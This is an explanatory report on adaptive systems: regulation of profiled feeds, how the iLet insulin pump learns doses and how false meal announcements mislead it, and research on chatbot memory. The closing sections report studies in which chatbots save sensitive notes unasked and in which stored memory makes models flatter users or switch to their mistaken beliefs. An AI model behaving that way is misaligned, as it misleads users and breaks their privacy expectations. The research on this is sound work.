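The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has included these duties in wider investigations. In October 2024 it opened proceedings against the shopping site Temu, partly over whether the site disclosed the main parameters of its recommendations and offered an easily accessible option without profiling. In June 2025 it accepted legally binding commitments from AliExpress, another shopping site, some of which concerned the transparency of its recommendations.

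Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but switched users back to the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved to another section. On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the feed without profiling easier to reach for users in the Netherlands and to preserve their choice. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million, and said it would appeal.

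## Insulin pumps that learn their user's doses

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose (sugar) from the blood, so they must inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high and can make the blood dangerously acidic. Too much makes glucose fall, which can cause confusion or unconsciousness if the drop is severe. Automated insulin delivery combines a sensor that measures glucose under the skin every few minutes, an algorithm that calculates a dose, and a pump that delivers it. If the system learns the wrong thing about its user, the doses it gives can put that person in hospital.

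Most automated systems need the user to enter dose settings and count the carbohydrate in meals. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, from the American company Beta Bionics, requires neither. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in May 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes (American College of Physicians, *Bionic pancreas cleared for patients with type 1 diabetes*, 2023).

### Starting from body weight

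The iLet insulin pump starts giving insulin once the user enters her weight. Other pumps also require a basal rate (the background insulin for each hour), a carbohydrate ratio (how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers) and a correction factor (how far one unit lowers her glucose). Beta Bionics' guide for clinicians, *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024), explains that the iLet does not accept these settings. The pump calculates doses from her glucose readings, the insulin it has already given and the meals she announces.

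The pump uses three algorithms to dose insulin. One sets the background insulin every five minutes and can stop it when glucose is low or falling fast. Another adds correction doses when glucose rises well above the target. The third gives a dose when the user announces a meal.

The learned profile has a part for each algorithm: 288 baseline doses of background insulin, one for every five minutes of the day; a measure of how strongly to correct high glucose; and separate doses for breakfast, lunch and dinner. If the user falls ill and needs more insulin, the pump gradually increases the dose it gives for the same glucose reading. Beta Bionics estimates that this adjustment can take 24 to 48 hours.

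Fixed limits apply whatever the pump learns. For example, background insulin can't exceed 0.045 units per hour for each kilogram of body weight, which is 2.7 units per hour for someone who weighs 60 kg. If a user enters a weight far below their real one, the limit may leave them short of insulin, and the pump can't raise it by learning.

The only dosing setting an iLet user can change is the glucose target. The default is 120 mg/dl (6.7 mmol/l), and users can change it to 110 or 130 and set a different target for sleep. According to Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Educational Resource Guide*, they cannot give a correction dose, choose the insulin for a meal or change how the iLet automates delivery. The pump therefore works in automatic mode. Suggestion mode would hardly be practical, since it could mean 288 questions a day. Beta Bionics left out most alarms for high glucose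 because users could do nothing but wait.

### Meals without counting

To announce a meal, the user chooses breakfast, lunch or dinner and then "Usual for me", "Less" or "More". These sizes are relative to the amount of carbohydrate she normally eats at that meal. If she usually has half an English muffin for breakfast and a large plate of pasta for dinner, she chooses "Usual for me" for both. "Less" delivers half the usual dose, and "More" delivers one and a half times the usual dose.

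The iLet is designed to give 75% of the insulin for a meal at once and leave the rest to its correction algorithm. It adds up the meal dose and the corrections over the next four hours, and uses the total to adjust the dose for later meals of that type.

The pump learns only from meals that meet certain conditions. If the user announces a second meal between one and four hours after the first, the pump discards the first meal and the mix of doses that follows. With the default target, it also ignores any meal that begins or ends with glucose above 200 mg/dl. High glucose may mean that the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body, has failed, in which case the pump would be learning from insulin that never reached the user.

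The Nest had no such filter when a visiting daughter turned the temperature down. But the iLet's filter can also exclude useful evidence, because glucose may end above 200 when the meal dose was too small. To help the pump learn, Beta Bionics therefore advises a user whose doses haven't adapted to avoid large meals for a few days and leave at least four hours between meals and snacks. The only sign of progress on the pump itself is that "Less" becomes available for a meal after its dose has adapted for the first time.

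### Learning to leave the pump alone

Beta Bionics' *Transitioning to the iLet Bionic Pancreas System* warns new users that it "can be hard to let go". The iLet doses conservatively at first for most people, so they may see high readings in the first few days and have no way to correct them. Someone who has managed her own doses for years might reasonably conclude that she did it better than the pump.

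*Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes* describes interviews with five people aged 15 to 18 who had moved to automated systems. They struggled to trust the technology at first. Seeing their glucose levels helped, although so much information could also be stressful. Users learn something about how the pump behaves from each check, so frequent checking at the start need not mean that trust has failed. The five already had well-controlled diabetes, so they had more to lose than most if the pump performed badly.

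A single glucose check can mislead, however. The iLet assumes that insulin peaks in the blood 65 minutes after a dose, so a user who sees 190 mg/dl and a rising arrow can't tell whether the insulin already in her body will be enough. The title of an interview study with 20 automated-pump users aged 15 to 25, *Obviously, Nothing's Gonna Happen in Five Minutes*, describes the problem well.

Leaving the pump alone may be hardest when the user's glucose is low. By then the iLet has already stopped giving insulin, so she may need less sugar than she used to. If she eats her old amount, her glucose rebounds, the pump gives more insulin, and her glucose can fall too low again. To avoid this "roller coaster", the iLet gives no corrections for an hour after a reading below 60 mg/dl.

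She might also announce her next meal as smaller than it is, which Beta Bionics calls a "reverse correction" and advises against. In a video accompanying Beta Bionics' *Meal Announcements Guide for iLet Bionic Pancreas*, Mark Heyman, a diabetes psychologist who uses an iLet, acknowledges the temptation to step in like this. Taking back control after a bad experience is understandable, but she can do so on the iLet only by giving it false information, disconnecting it or pausing insulin.

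### What false meals teach the pump

Announcing a meal is also the only way to make the iLet give a dose on request, so a user who wants more insulin may exaggerate the size of a meal or announce one she isn't eating.

Suppose her usual breakfast needs 8 units over four hours (the figures are invented). Once the pump has adapted, "Usual for me" delivers 6 units at once, and corrections supply the other 2. For simplicity, assume the pump recalculates the dose after every breakfast and allows for the meal size she announced.

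She now announces the same breakfast as "More". The first time, she gets 9 units, one more than she needs, and the pump adds no corrections. It calculates that a "More" breakfast takes 9 units and a usual one takes 6, so it lowers the usual dose to 75% of 6, or 4.5 units. The next day, "More" delivers 6.75 units and corrections bring the total to 8, so the pump lowers the usual dose to 4. From then on, "More" delivers 6 units, the same dose she got before she started exaggerating.

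| Announced every day for the same breakfast | Given at once, first day | Given at once, after adapting | What "Usual for me" would now deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Usual for me" | 6 units | 6 units | 6 units |
| "More" | 9 units | 6 units | 4 units |
| "Less" | 3 units | 6 units | 12 units |

If a meal needs N units and she always announces it as m times its usual size, the stored dose settles at 0.75N/m. The pump multiplies that by m and delivers 0.75N, so the exaggeration cancels out. She is trying to train the device, like the Nest owners who turned the dial to shape the schedule, but the pump's adjustments undo her effort within days.

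The danger comes when she stops announcing "Less" out of caution and switches to "Usual for me". She then gets 12 units for a breakfast that needs 8. Beta Bionics describes a nearly identical case, in which a nervous user suddenly receives about twice the dose she is used to. She can't simply correct the breakfast dose. The company suggests that she keep carbohydrates at hand until the pump readjusts, or that her clinician do a factory reset, which erases everything the pump has learned.

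Announcing a meal without eating has a different effect. Suppose she does this to bring down a reading of 190 mg/dl. The pump gives 6 units, makes no corrections and lowers the usual dose to 4.5, so the dose for her next real breakfast is 1.5 units short. If her reading had been 210, the filter would have stopped the pump from learning anything, though the 6 units could still have caused a low. A false announcement can therefore change the next breakfast dose on one day and not on another, which makes it hard for her to work out what the pump is learning from her.

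A clinician may be able to spot a patient who nearly always chooses "Less" when announcing meals. In March 2026, Beta Bionics introduced reports that flag missed meal announcements, frequent pauses in insulin and rebound highs (Beta Bionics, 2026). The reports list "mostly usual meal announcements" as a success, so this patient should stand out.

### Thirteen weeks against standard care

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports the main trial of the iLet. The trial lasted 13 weeks and included 326 people aged 6 to 79 at 16 American centres. The researchers randomly assigned 219 of them to the iLet, and the other 107 kept their usual way of taking insulin and used a glucose sensor. Thirty per cent of this comparison group already had a partly automated pump.

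The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. The usual goal is below 7%, but only about a fifth of Americans with type 1 diabetes reach it.

| | iLet, before | iLet, during or after | Standard care, before | Standard care, during or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 7.9% | 7.3% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Average glucose (mg/dl) | 187 | 164 | 190 | 181 |
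| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dl | 51% | 65% | 51% | 54% |
| Time below 54 mg/dl (median) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

After adjustment, HbA1c was half a percentage point lower with the iLet than in the comparison group, and iLet users spent 2.6 more hours a day in the target range. The differences in sensor readings appeared within four weeks and then stayed stable, which is consistent with the pump doing most of its learning early. When 90 people from the comparison group later used the iLet for 13 weeks, their average HbA1c fell from 7.7% to 7.1%.

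The evidence on severe lows, in which a person needs someone else's help, is less reassuring. The iLet group had ten and the smaller comparison group had three, or 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 people per year. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 13 events, the trial could have missed a substantial increase. Time below 54 mg/dl, which the sensors measured continuously, is better evidence, and it was almost the same in both groups.

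The iLet group also had 214 reported episodes of high glucose, compared with two in the other group. Most of that gap arose because the trial's rules required researchers to report infusion-set failures only for the iLet. The iLet's results may have benefited from its users' 64 unscheduled visits, compared with 12 in the other group, and from everyone knowing which treatment they were getting. Two of the researchers were employees and shareholders of Beta Bionics, which also helped fund the trial.

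Nineteen people, about 9% of the iLet group, stopped using the device before the trial ended. The trial compared the whole device with standard care, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from learning users' doses and how much from automatic corrections around the clock.

### Results from ordinary use

*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a 2025 review of four randomised 13-week comparisons, found HbA1c reductions of about 0.5 to 0.6 points, with minimal increases in low blood sugar. The four comparisons may not be independent, since Russell and colleagues also published separate reports on the adults and the children in their trial.

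*FDA clears Beta Bionics Mint patch pump; 3D Intelligence 510(k) submitted* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of a filing by the manufacturer, gives results for a much larger group of 14,952 users. Their average HbA1c was 8.9% before the iLet and 7.3% afterwards, though the second figure is an estimate from their sensor readings.

This 1.6-point improvement is about three times the effect in the trial, but the two figures measure different things. The users started with higher HbA1c, and the trial found larger benefits in such people. There was no comparison group, and some people may have changed pumps when their control was unusually poor and would have improved anyway. The "before" figure also comes from a blood test, while the "after" figure is an estimate.

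In June 2026, Beta Bionics (2026) began publishing these results continuously for every user with a recorded starting HbA1c and at least two weeks of uploaded data. The two-week rule leaves out anyone who gave up in the first fortnight, when trust is probably hardest to establish, even though the company advertises "no exclusions". Outsiders can see this omission because the company publishes its criteria.

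A smaller study suggests that the iLet does not depend on specialist care. According to Healio (2025), 97% of the adults had average glucose below 183 mg/dl after two weeks, with no difference between patients of endocrinologists and those of primary care doctors, or between those who started in person and those who started by video.

### When the pump stops

Beta Bionics tells clinicians that iLet users "may well become less accustomed to choosing their own insulin doses". It therefore requires the doctor who prescribes the pump to approve a written plan for dangerously high glucose. The warning is based on the manufacturer's expectation, and the published results of the 2022 trial include no test of whether people were worse at dosing themselves after 13 weeks. But the concern is plausible, and it applies most to children who start on such a pump and may never learn to choose their own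 doses.

In the trial, infusion sets failed at a rate of about 1.3% per day, or nearly five times a year. Changing the set usually solves the problem, but if both glucose and ketones (acids that build up when the body lacks insulin) are high, the plan is for the user to disconnect the pump for 90 minutes and inject insulin. The user has to disconnect because the iLet has no way to record injected insulin and might add a second dose on top of the first.

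When the sensor fails, the iLet uses its stored background doses. After the first week of use, it prompts the user for a fingerstick reading every four hours and stops all insulin if the user doesn't enter one, or after 72 hours without a sensor. The user then needs another way to take insulin.

The pump's Insulin History screen displays the user's total daily insulin, her total background insulin and the dose for a usual breakfast, lunch and dinner. She or her clinician can calculate a correction factor by dividing 1,800 by her total daily insulin. If she uses 45 units a day, one unit should lower her glucose by about 40 mg/dl, so she would need 4 units to go from 280 to 120.

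This lets a user read part of her learned profile when she needs it, but it helps only if the profile is accurate. The user who always announced "Less" would find 12 units listed for breakfast. If she injected that amount, she would take twice her usual meal dose, and no algorithm would reduce her background insulin afterwards.

A user could keep in practice by guessing the dose for a meal and then looking up what the pump gave. This would take little time and would not put her at risk. Lee and See's pilots spotted failures better after a short spell of manual monitoring, which suggests that such practice might help, but nobody seems to have tested it with insulin.

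### With settings and without

The other main approach is to automate background insulin and leave the user in charge of meals. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, has adjustable basal rates, carbohydrate ratios and correction factors, according to a comparison by Stony Brook Medicine (2023). If a user's ratio is 10 grams of carbohydrate per unit of insulin, a breakfast with 60 grams gets 6 units. If her blood sugar is high after breakfast all week, she can change the ratio to 8 grams and get 7.5 units the next morning, whereas on an iLet she would have to wait for the pump to learn the larger dose.

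Russell and colleagues argue for removing the settings because wrong settings and miscounted meals cause poor glucose control. Without them, someone who finds the arithmetic difficult, or is tired of doing it several times a day, has fewer chances to make a mistake. In earlier trials, Control-IQ increased time in the target range by 11 percentage points compared with an ordinary pump and sensor, and the iLet achieved the same increase compared with standard care, with much less work for the user. However, the trials had different participants and comparison groups, and no trial of this size has compared the two systems directly.

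The argument for adjustable settings is that users have information the pump can't get. A woman who starts a course of steroids tomorrow knows that she will need more insulin, and with Control-IQ she can change her settings in advance. The iLet will respond only when her glucose rises, and may then take a day or two to catch up. People who suddenly exercise or change their diet have a similar problem, but a more dangerous one, because their glucose may fall too low. Beta Bionics advises anyone who sharply cuts carbohydrates to carry a source of them in case of low glucose until the pump's meal doses adapt.

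Skilled users also have the least to gain. Among trial participants whose HbA1c was already below 7%, the iLet made no significant difference to HbA1c on average, and some participants' levels got worse. Two children needed more insulin than the algorithm allowed and were also prescribed long-acting insulin.

Open-source systems such as OpenAPS and AndroidAPS are at the opposite extreme from the iLet. Users install these systems themselves and can read and alter the code. They suit people who want to understand and adjust everything, and who accept responsibility for what they change. Even in these systems, detailed input may matter less than users expect. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a camp study in which 16 adolescents used a version of AndroidAPS for three days with carbohydrate counts, three with rough meal sizes and three with no meal announcements. Their glucose was in the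 target range between 80% and 83% of the time under all three conditions. The study was too small and short to detect modest differences, and it did not test the freedom to make adjustments because the researchers had locked the software.

Beta Bionics's next algorithm, 3D Intelligence, lets users choose among three versions. secwatch.observer's *Beta Bionics wins FDA clearance for 3D Intelligence algorithm* (2026) lists them as Original; Optimized, which has enhanced learning; and Conservative, which gives more protection against low blood sugar. Users regain some choice without again having to set numbers they can get wrong.

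The company also plans to test an algorithm that needs no meal announcements, and other developers are working on the same idea. One such system, CamAPS HX, has no carbohydrate entry or mealtime dosing. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* (Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with its users after eight weeks. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a first trial of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm in 24 adults, whose results suggested that it might keep glucose on target without announcements. Without meal announcements, users couldn't mislead the pump about what they eat, but they would also lose their last way to give it information before their glucose changes.

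### Approving changes in advance

An iLet adjusts its user's doses every day, using rules that stay the same until Beta Bionics releases new software. The FDA cleared those rules, so it doesn't need to review each user's doses. A company normally has to apply for clearance again if it wants to change the rules significantly.

Beta Bionics' 3D Intelligence algorithm went through this process. In October 2026, the company announced that it had withdrawn its application after discussions with the FDA and would resubmit it with more data from simulated patients (Beta Bionics, 2026). On December 3, it announced that the FDA had cleared the algorithm (RTTNews, *Beta Bionics' 3D Intelligence Algorithm Wins FDA Clearance*, 2026).

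A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get permission for certain changes before making them. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for devices with AI software two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer then needs no new application to release a change that fits the plan and passes the tests.

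A plan for a pump might, for instance, allow the manufacturer to change how quickly meal doses adapt, within set limits. It could require that simulated patients of every age group spend less than 1% of the time with glucose below 54 mg/dl. The manufacturer could release a faster version only if it met this standard. Removing meal announcements would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

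Such a plan can cover both updates for everyone and software that adapts differently to each patient. It shows the regulator how far the software may change, but a version that passes the safety tests may still behave in ways its users don't expect, as chatbots did when they changed without notice. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will inform users about updates. A plan could also limit the share of existing users whose glucose control gets worse after an update, which would apply the idea of a compatible update to insulin dosing.

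### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules on over-reliance and continued learning for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. A closed-loop insulin pump needs this assessment, so it would be covered if its algorithm met the Act's definition of AI. The iLet is sold only in the United States, according to the review *Closed-loop therapy*.

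Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

A pump like the iLet fits this awkwardly, because its user can disconnect it but can't override individual doses. A manufacturer could argue that allowing manual doses would be more dangerous than preventing them, and the word "proportionate" leaves room for that argument. A stop button isn't enough, because a person with type 1 diabetes is safe without insulin only for a short time. She also needs a backup supply and the knowledge to use it.

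The article also seems to be written for professionals. It refers to people whom an organisation assigns to oversee a system it uses, whereas a pump's user mostly oversees it alone at home, and is often asleep while it runs.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after they go on sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also take measures against such feedback loops. An insulin pump can create one when its breakfast dose is too large. The user's blood sugar falls too low, the user eats too much sugar, and the pump gives more insulin to correct the rebound. It then counts that correction as insulin the breakfast needed, so the breakfast dose stays too large. The iLet reduces this risk by pausing corrections after a low and by learning from a meal only under certain conditions.

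These requirements do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them until August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices and other products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

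## Chatbot memory: what the assistant stores about its user

The user of an iLet pump can look up the breakfast dose the pump has learned but can't edit it. A chatbot with a memory keeps part of what it has learned about its user as plain sentences, such as "User is vegetarian", and usually lets the user delete them. These sentences are easy to read, but it is much harder to know when and how they will affect an answer.

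### From a remark to a later prompt

The language model itself doesn't change when someone chats with it. Its weights stay the same, and it can't look back at a conversation that has ended. Memory is extra software that stores text and shows some of it to the model later. The details vary, but there are usually five steps:

1. The user mentions something about herself. While asking for a recipe, for instance, she says that she is vegetarian.
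2. A model decides whether any of this might be useful later. According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, this can happen after each message, as in ChatGPT, or at the end of a session, as in Claude.
3. The program writes a short note, or adds the whole conversation to an index that it can search.
4. When the user asks something new, the program retrieves stored text. It may take every note or only those that seem relevant.
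5. It inserts this text into the prompt, often among the instructions that the model reads before the user's question.

Many assistants insert all their notes about the user every time, without selecting the relevant ones. The model then has to determine that a note about the user's diet matters for a dinner party but not for a tax return.

The alternative is to filter the notes first. A common method turns each note and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keeps only the notes whose numbers are close enough to the question's. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on cases they had chosen to be difficult. With no filter, irrelevant notes distorted the answer in 50% of cases, and a strict filter reduced this to zero. But with the strict filter, the model failed to use a helpful note in 97% of cases, up from 20%, because the filter removed nearly every note.

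### Notes the user can read and inferences she can't

A chatbot that can search its user's old chats may infer facts about her that aren't in any written note. For example, if she has asked about morning sickness, nurseries and maternity pay, it may infer that she is pregnant. She can't delete this inference from a list, because the model makes it afresh when it answers.

Models can infer a good deal about users from ordinary chats. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked two models to guess each student's political views. The students judged the guesses reasonably accurate 45% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4 and 71% for GPT-4.1 Mini. When the models had no evidence to use, they often declined to guess.

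The main assistants differ in how much of their memory they show to users. ChatGPT has a list of saved memories that users can review, change and delete. Since April 2025 it has also been able to draw on past chats. Users can turn this off separately, but they can't see a complete list of what the model has taken from those chats. Claude's memory, which Anthropic introduced as an optional feature in 2025, produces a summary that users can read and edit. Google launched Gemini's memory of past chats in August 2025 and switched it on by default. All three offer chats that stay out of memory, called temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini and incognito chats in Claude.

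ChatGPT can display a message when it saves a note about the user, so here it acts and notifies. When it draws on old chats, it comes closer to acting silently. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a conversation doesn't delete the notes that came from it.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the memory entries ChatGPT had stored about real users. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their records under European data protection law and donated them to the study. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The records of 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 memory entries, and the other 15 participants had none.

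To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget". They found a request in only 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without a request, based on implicit input. This is consistent with what OpenAI told users on its help page in January 2026, that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

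A keyword search can miss requests such as "From now on, call me Anna", which contains none of the trigger words the paper gives. Those words are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The search can also count too many requests, since "note that the deadline is Friday" may be part of a request for help with an email. The true share of requested notes could well be higher than 4%, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that ChatGPT makes most notes without being asked.

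The researchers had GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's own models, label what the entries contained:

| Content of the entries | Share of entries | Agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, as European law defines it | 28% | 74% |
| Specially protected data, such as health or religion | 7% | 74% (one figure for both kinds of personal data) |
| Psychological content, such as wishes, beliefs or feelings | 52% | 93% |

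An agreement of 74% is only slightly better than always answering "no", which would be right for 72% of entries if 28% contain personal data. The 28% figure could still be roughly correct if GPT-4o wrongly flagged about as many entries as it missed, but its label on any one entry is unreliable. Two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from the legal definitions.

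The finding about health still matters, because OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. ChatGPT's saved memories contained health information for about 35% of participants. Some of them may have asked ChatGPT to save it, but the data include so few requests that most of them probably did not.

The psychological label was more reliable, but it covers a wide range of information. One entry recorded that a user feared failure, especially in career decisions. But 73% of the psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that includes any preference or goal. A note that someone wants to eat more vegetables would count, and few people would find it intrusive.

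### Faithful notes can still mislead

Dash and colleagues describe most of the notes as faithful to what users had said. Their headline figure measures word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in a note also appeared somewhere in the user's history, but only 47% appeared in the message that triggered the note. A long history contains most common words, so some overlap is inevitable. The history also included earlier notes, so a mistaken note could help to confirm a later one.

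A second, more convincing test used GPT-4o to judge whether each note followed from the history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Human annotators agreed with its ratings about 94% of the time on a sample of 50. Some of the apparently unsupported notes probably came from files users had uploaded, which GPT-4o couldn't access.

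The mistakes show how ChatGPT can record a request as a fact about the user. One person typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The guess is reasonable, but the person might have been making a playlist for someone else. Neither test could show whether a note was still true months later, or whether the user had wanted ChatGPT to keep it.

### A warning before the message goes out

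Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield to help people avoid having ChatGPT save sensitive notes about them. They trained freely available models on examples of ChatGPT's notes so that the tool could predict what ChatGPT might save from a message before the user sent it. If the predicted note was sensitive, the tool suggested a more general wording. For example, it suggested replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

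The researchers tested the rewording on 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that the reworded message revealed less about the user in 94% of cases with one training method and in all cases with another. Human annotators found that ChatGPT's answers remained useful in 87% and 91% of cases respectively.

The tool, like exception flagging on a thermostat, lets people mark what the system shouldn't learn from, but it acts before the system has the information. Its suggestions suit questions with a general answer. Someone who asks whether her own symptoms could be diabetes needs to describe them, and she would get a less useful reply if she left out her age and test results. OpenAI would still receive the reworded question, and a series of general questions about cannabis could reveal much of what the original wording would have. No users tried the tool, so it is unclear how many would accept its suggestions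 or tire of them.

### What 18 people thought memory was

People can protect themselves only if they know roughly what the system keeps. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students, and found four mental models:

- Some thought that memory lasted only as long as one chat window. A person who believes this may mention something private and assume that closing the window erases it.
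- Some thought that their chats became part of the model's training data. They worried that the chatbot might repeat their information to strangers.
- Some thought that the chatbot summarised what they said and kept the important points, which is close to how saved notes work.
- Some said they had no idea, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

The participants used many different chatbots, and several may have been describing one without a lasting memory. Their belief about chat windows would then have been correct for that product but wrong for chatbots that had one. Training is separate from memory, and some companies train models on users' chats, depending on the settings.

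Several participants had seen memory go wrong. A doctoral student in combustion engineering found that old questions about combustion turned up in answers about unrelated courses. Another participant said a chatbot kept rewriting code to fit the first requirement he had given it, until he gave up and started again in a new environment. One person had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. He said the chatbot showed which memory it had updated but never which one it was using.

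Participants asked to approve notes before the chatbot saved them, to set a date for deleting them, and to see a warning when a new note contradicted an old one. They wanted separate memories for separate parts of their lives, and a way to see which memory had influenced an answer. They also wanted to see and delete what the chatbot had inferred, along with how confident it was. One participant doubted that deleting a memory on the screen removed it from the company's database.

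Zhang and colleagues propose suggestion mode for new notes, which would stay "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects them. They also warn that too many such choices tire people out. Judging by the donated ChatGPT records, approving notes would probably be manageable for most users. The 2,050 entries average about 32 for each person who had any, accumulated over at least three months. Even in the conversations where ChatGPT saved something, it did so after only about one message in 11. Approving inferences would be harder, because a model can draw a new one each time it answers.

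### Knowing about an allergy and recommending peanuts

A user who wants to check a chatbot's memory will probably ask it a question, such as "Do I have any allergies?" A correct answer shows that the chatbot can recall her allergies, but not that it will take them into account when she asks it to suggest a restaurant dish.

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested separately whether systems could recall a user's preferences and whether they applied them. They created chat histories for 50 invented people with a total of 1,000 preferences, and fed the histories to 16 systems. For each preference, one test asked about it directly. The other set a task where the preference mattered but wasn't mentioned, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with a pollen allergy. A system passed the second test if its answer took better account of the preference than the same model's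 answer without any memory.

The histories also came in three versions. In the first, the person stated the preference outright. In the second, it appeared in passing, for example in an email the person wanted the chatbot to polish. In the third, the person never stated the preference, but the conversation implied it. The table shows five of the systems. Mem0 is a separate program that extracts and retrieves notes, and the other four read the entire history each time.

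| System | Recalled if stated outright | Recalled if mentioned in passing | Recalled if implied | Acted on, of those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 9% | 11% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 98% | 31% | 52% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 37% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 99.5% | 56% | 81% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 49% | 80% | about two-thirds |

Even the best system failed to act on about a third of the preferences it could recall. The systems did worst with preferences about health, where forgetting has the most serious consequences. Someone who tests her chatbot by asking about her allergy could therefore trust it more than she should.

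To find the cause, the researchers examined the 722 cases in which Mem0's system had recalled a preference but not acted on it. Giving the model the relevant part of the old conversation fixed 31% of the failures, so in those cases the program hadn't retrieved it for the task. In another 53%, the model succeeded only when the researchers gave it the preference as a plain sentence. In the remaining 16%, it failed even when given a sentence like "This user has a pollen allergy." A clear written note would therefore help in many cases, but some failures would remain even with perfect notes.

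The invented histories were tidier than real ones, with only one relevant passage for each preference, so real systems may do worse. But the second test may have been too strict in some cases. If the model would have suggested an indoor picnic even without memory, memory couldn't improve the answer, so the system failed although its user would have been safe.

### When memory makes a chatbot agree

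A chatbot can also rely too heavily on what it has stored. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. Jain and colleagues measured how the students' chats affected sycophancy. They had five models give advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from an internet forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

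Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile that the researchers had extracted from that history. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
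| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile raised agreement much more than the full conversations it came from, perhaps partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. What the profile revealed about the student seemed to matter little, since neither the student's gender and politics nor how well the model understood the student's personality made a significant difference. Conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised agreement, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

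The researchers made the profiles themselves, because companies don't open their memory systems to this kind of test. A forum's verdict on a quarrel is also an opinion, so a model that sides with the user against it isn't necessarily wrong.

A later experiment avoided some of this uncertainty by using questions with agreed answers. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or right and wrong. They then asked a model a question to which that belief would give the wrong answer. The experiment isn't an exact replication, but it tests the same idea with other models and with three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

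| What the model could see | Science: correct | Science: switched to the user's error | Moral questions: correct | Moral questions: switched to the user's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 88% | 1% | 95% | 1% |
| The full earlier conversation | 88% | 1% | 90% | 6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 86% | 4% | 56% | 41% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86% | 3% | 62% | 34% |
| Notes from Zep | 86% | 4% | 79% | 18% |

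The "switched" columns count only questions that the model got right without any context. The effect on science questions was small. On moral questions, which had two possible answers, notes from Mem0 brought the model's accuracy close to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern on these questions, switching in 1.6% of cases with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. The researchers took the moral questions from a collection that excluded controversial standards, which weakens the objection that some people would want a chatbot to respect their recorded values.

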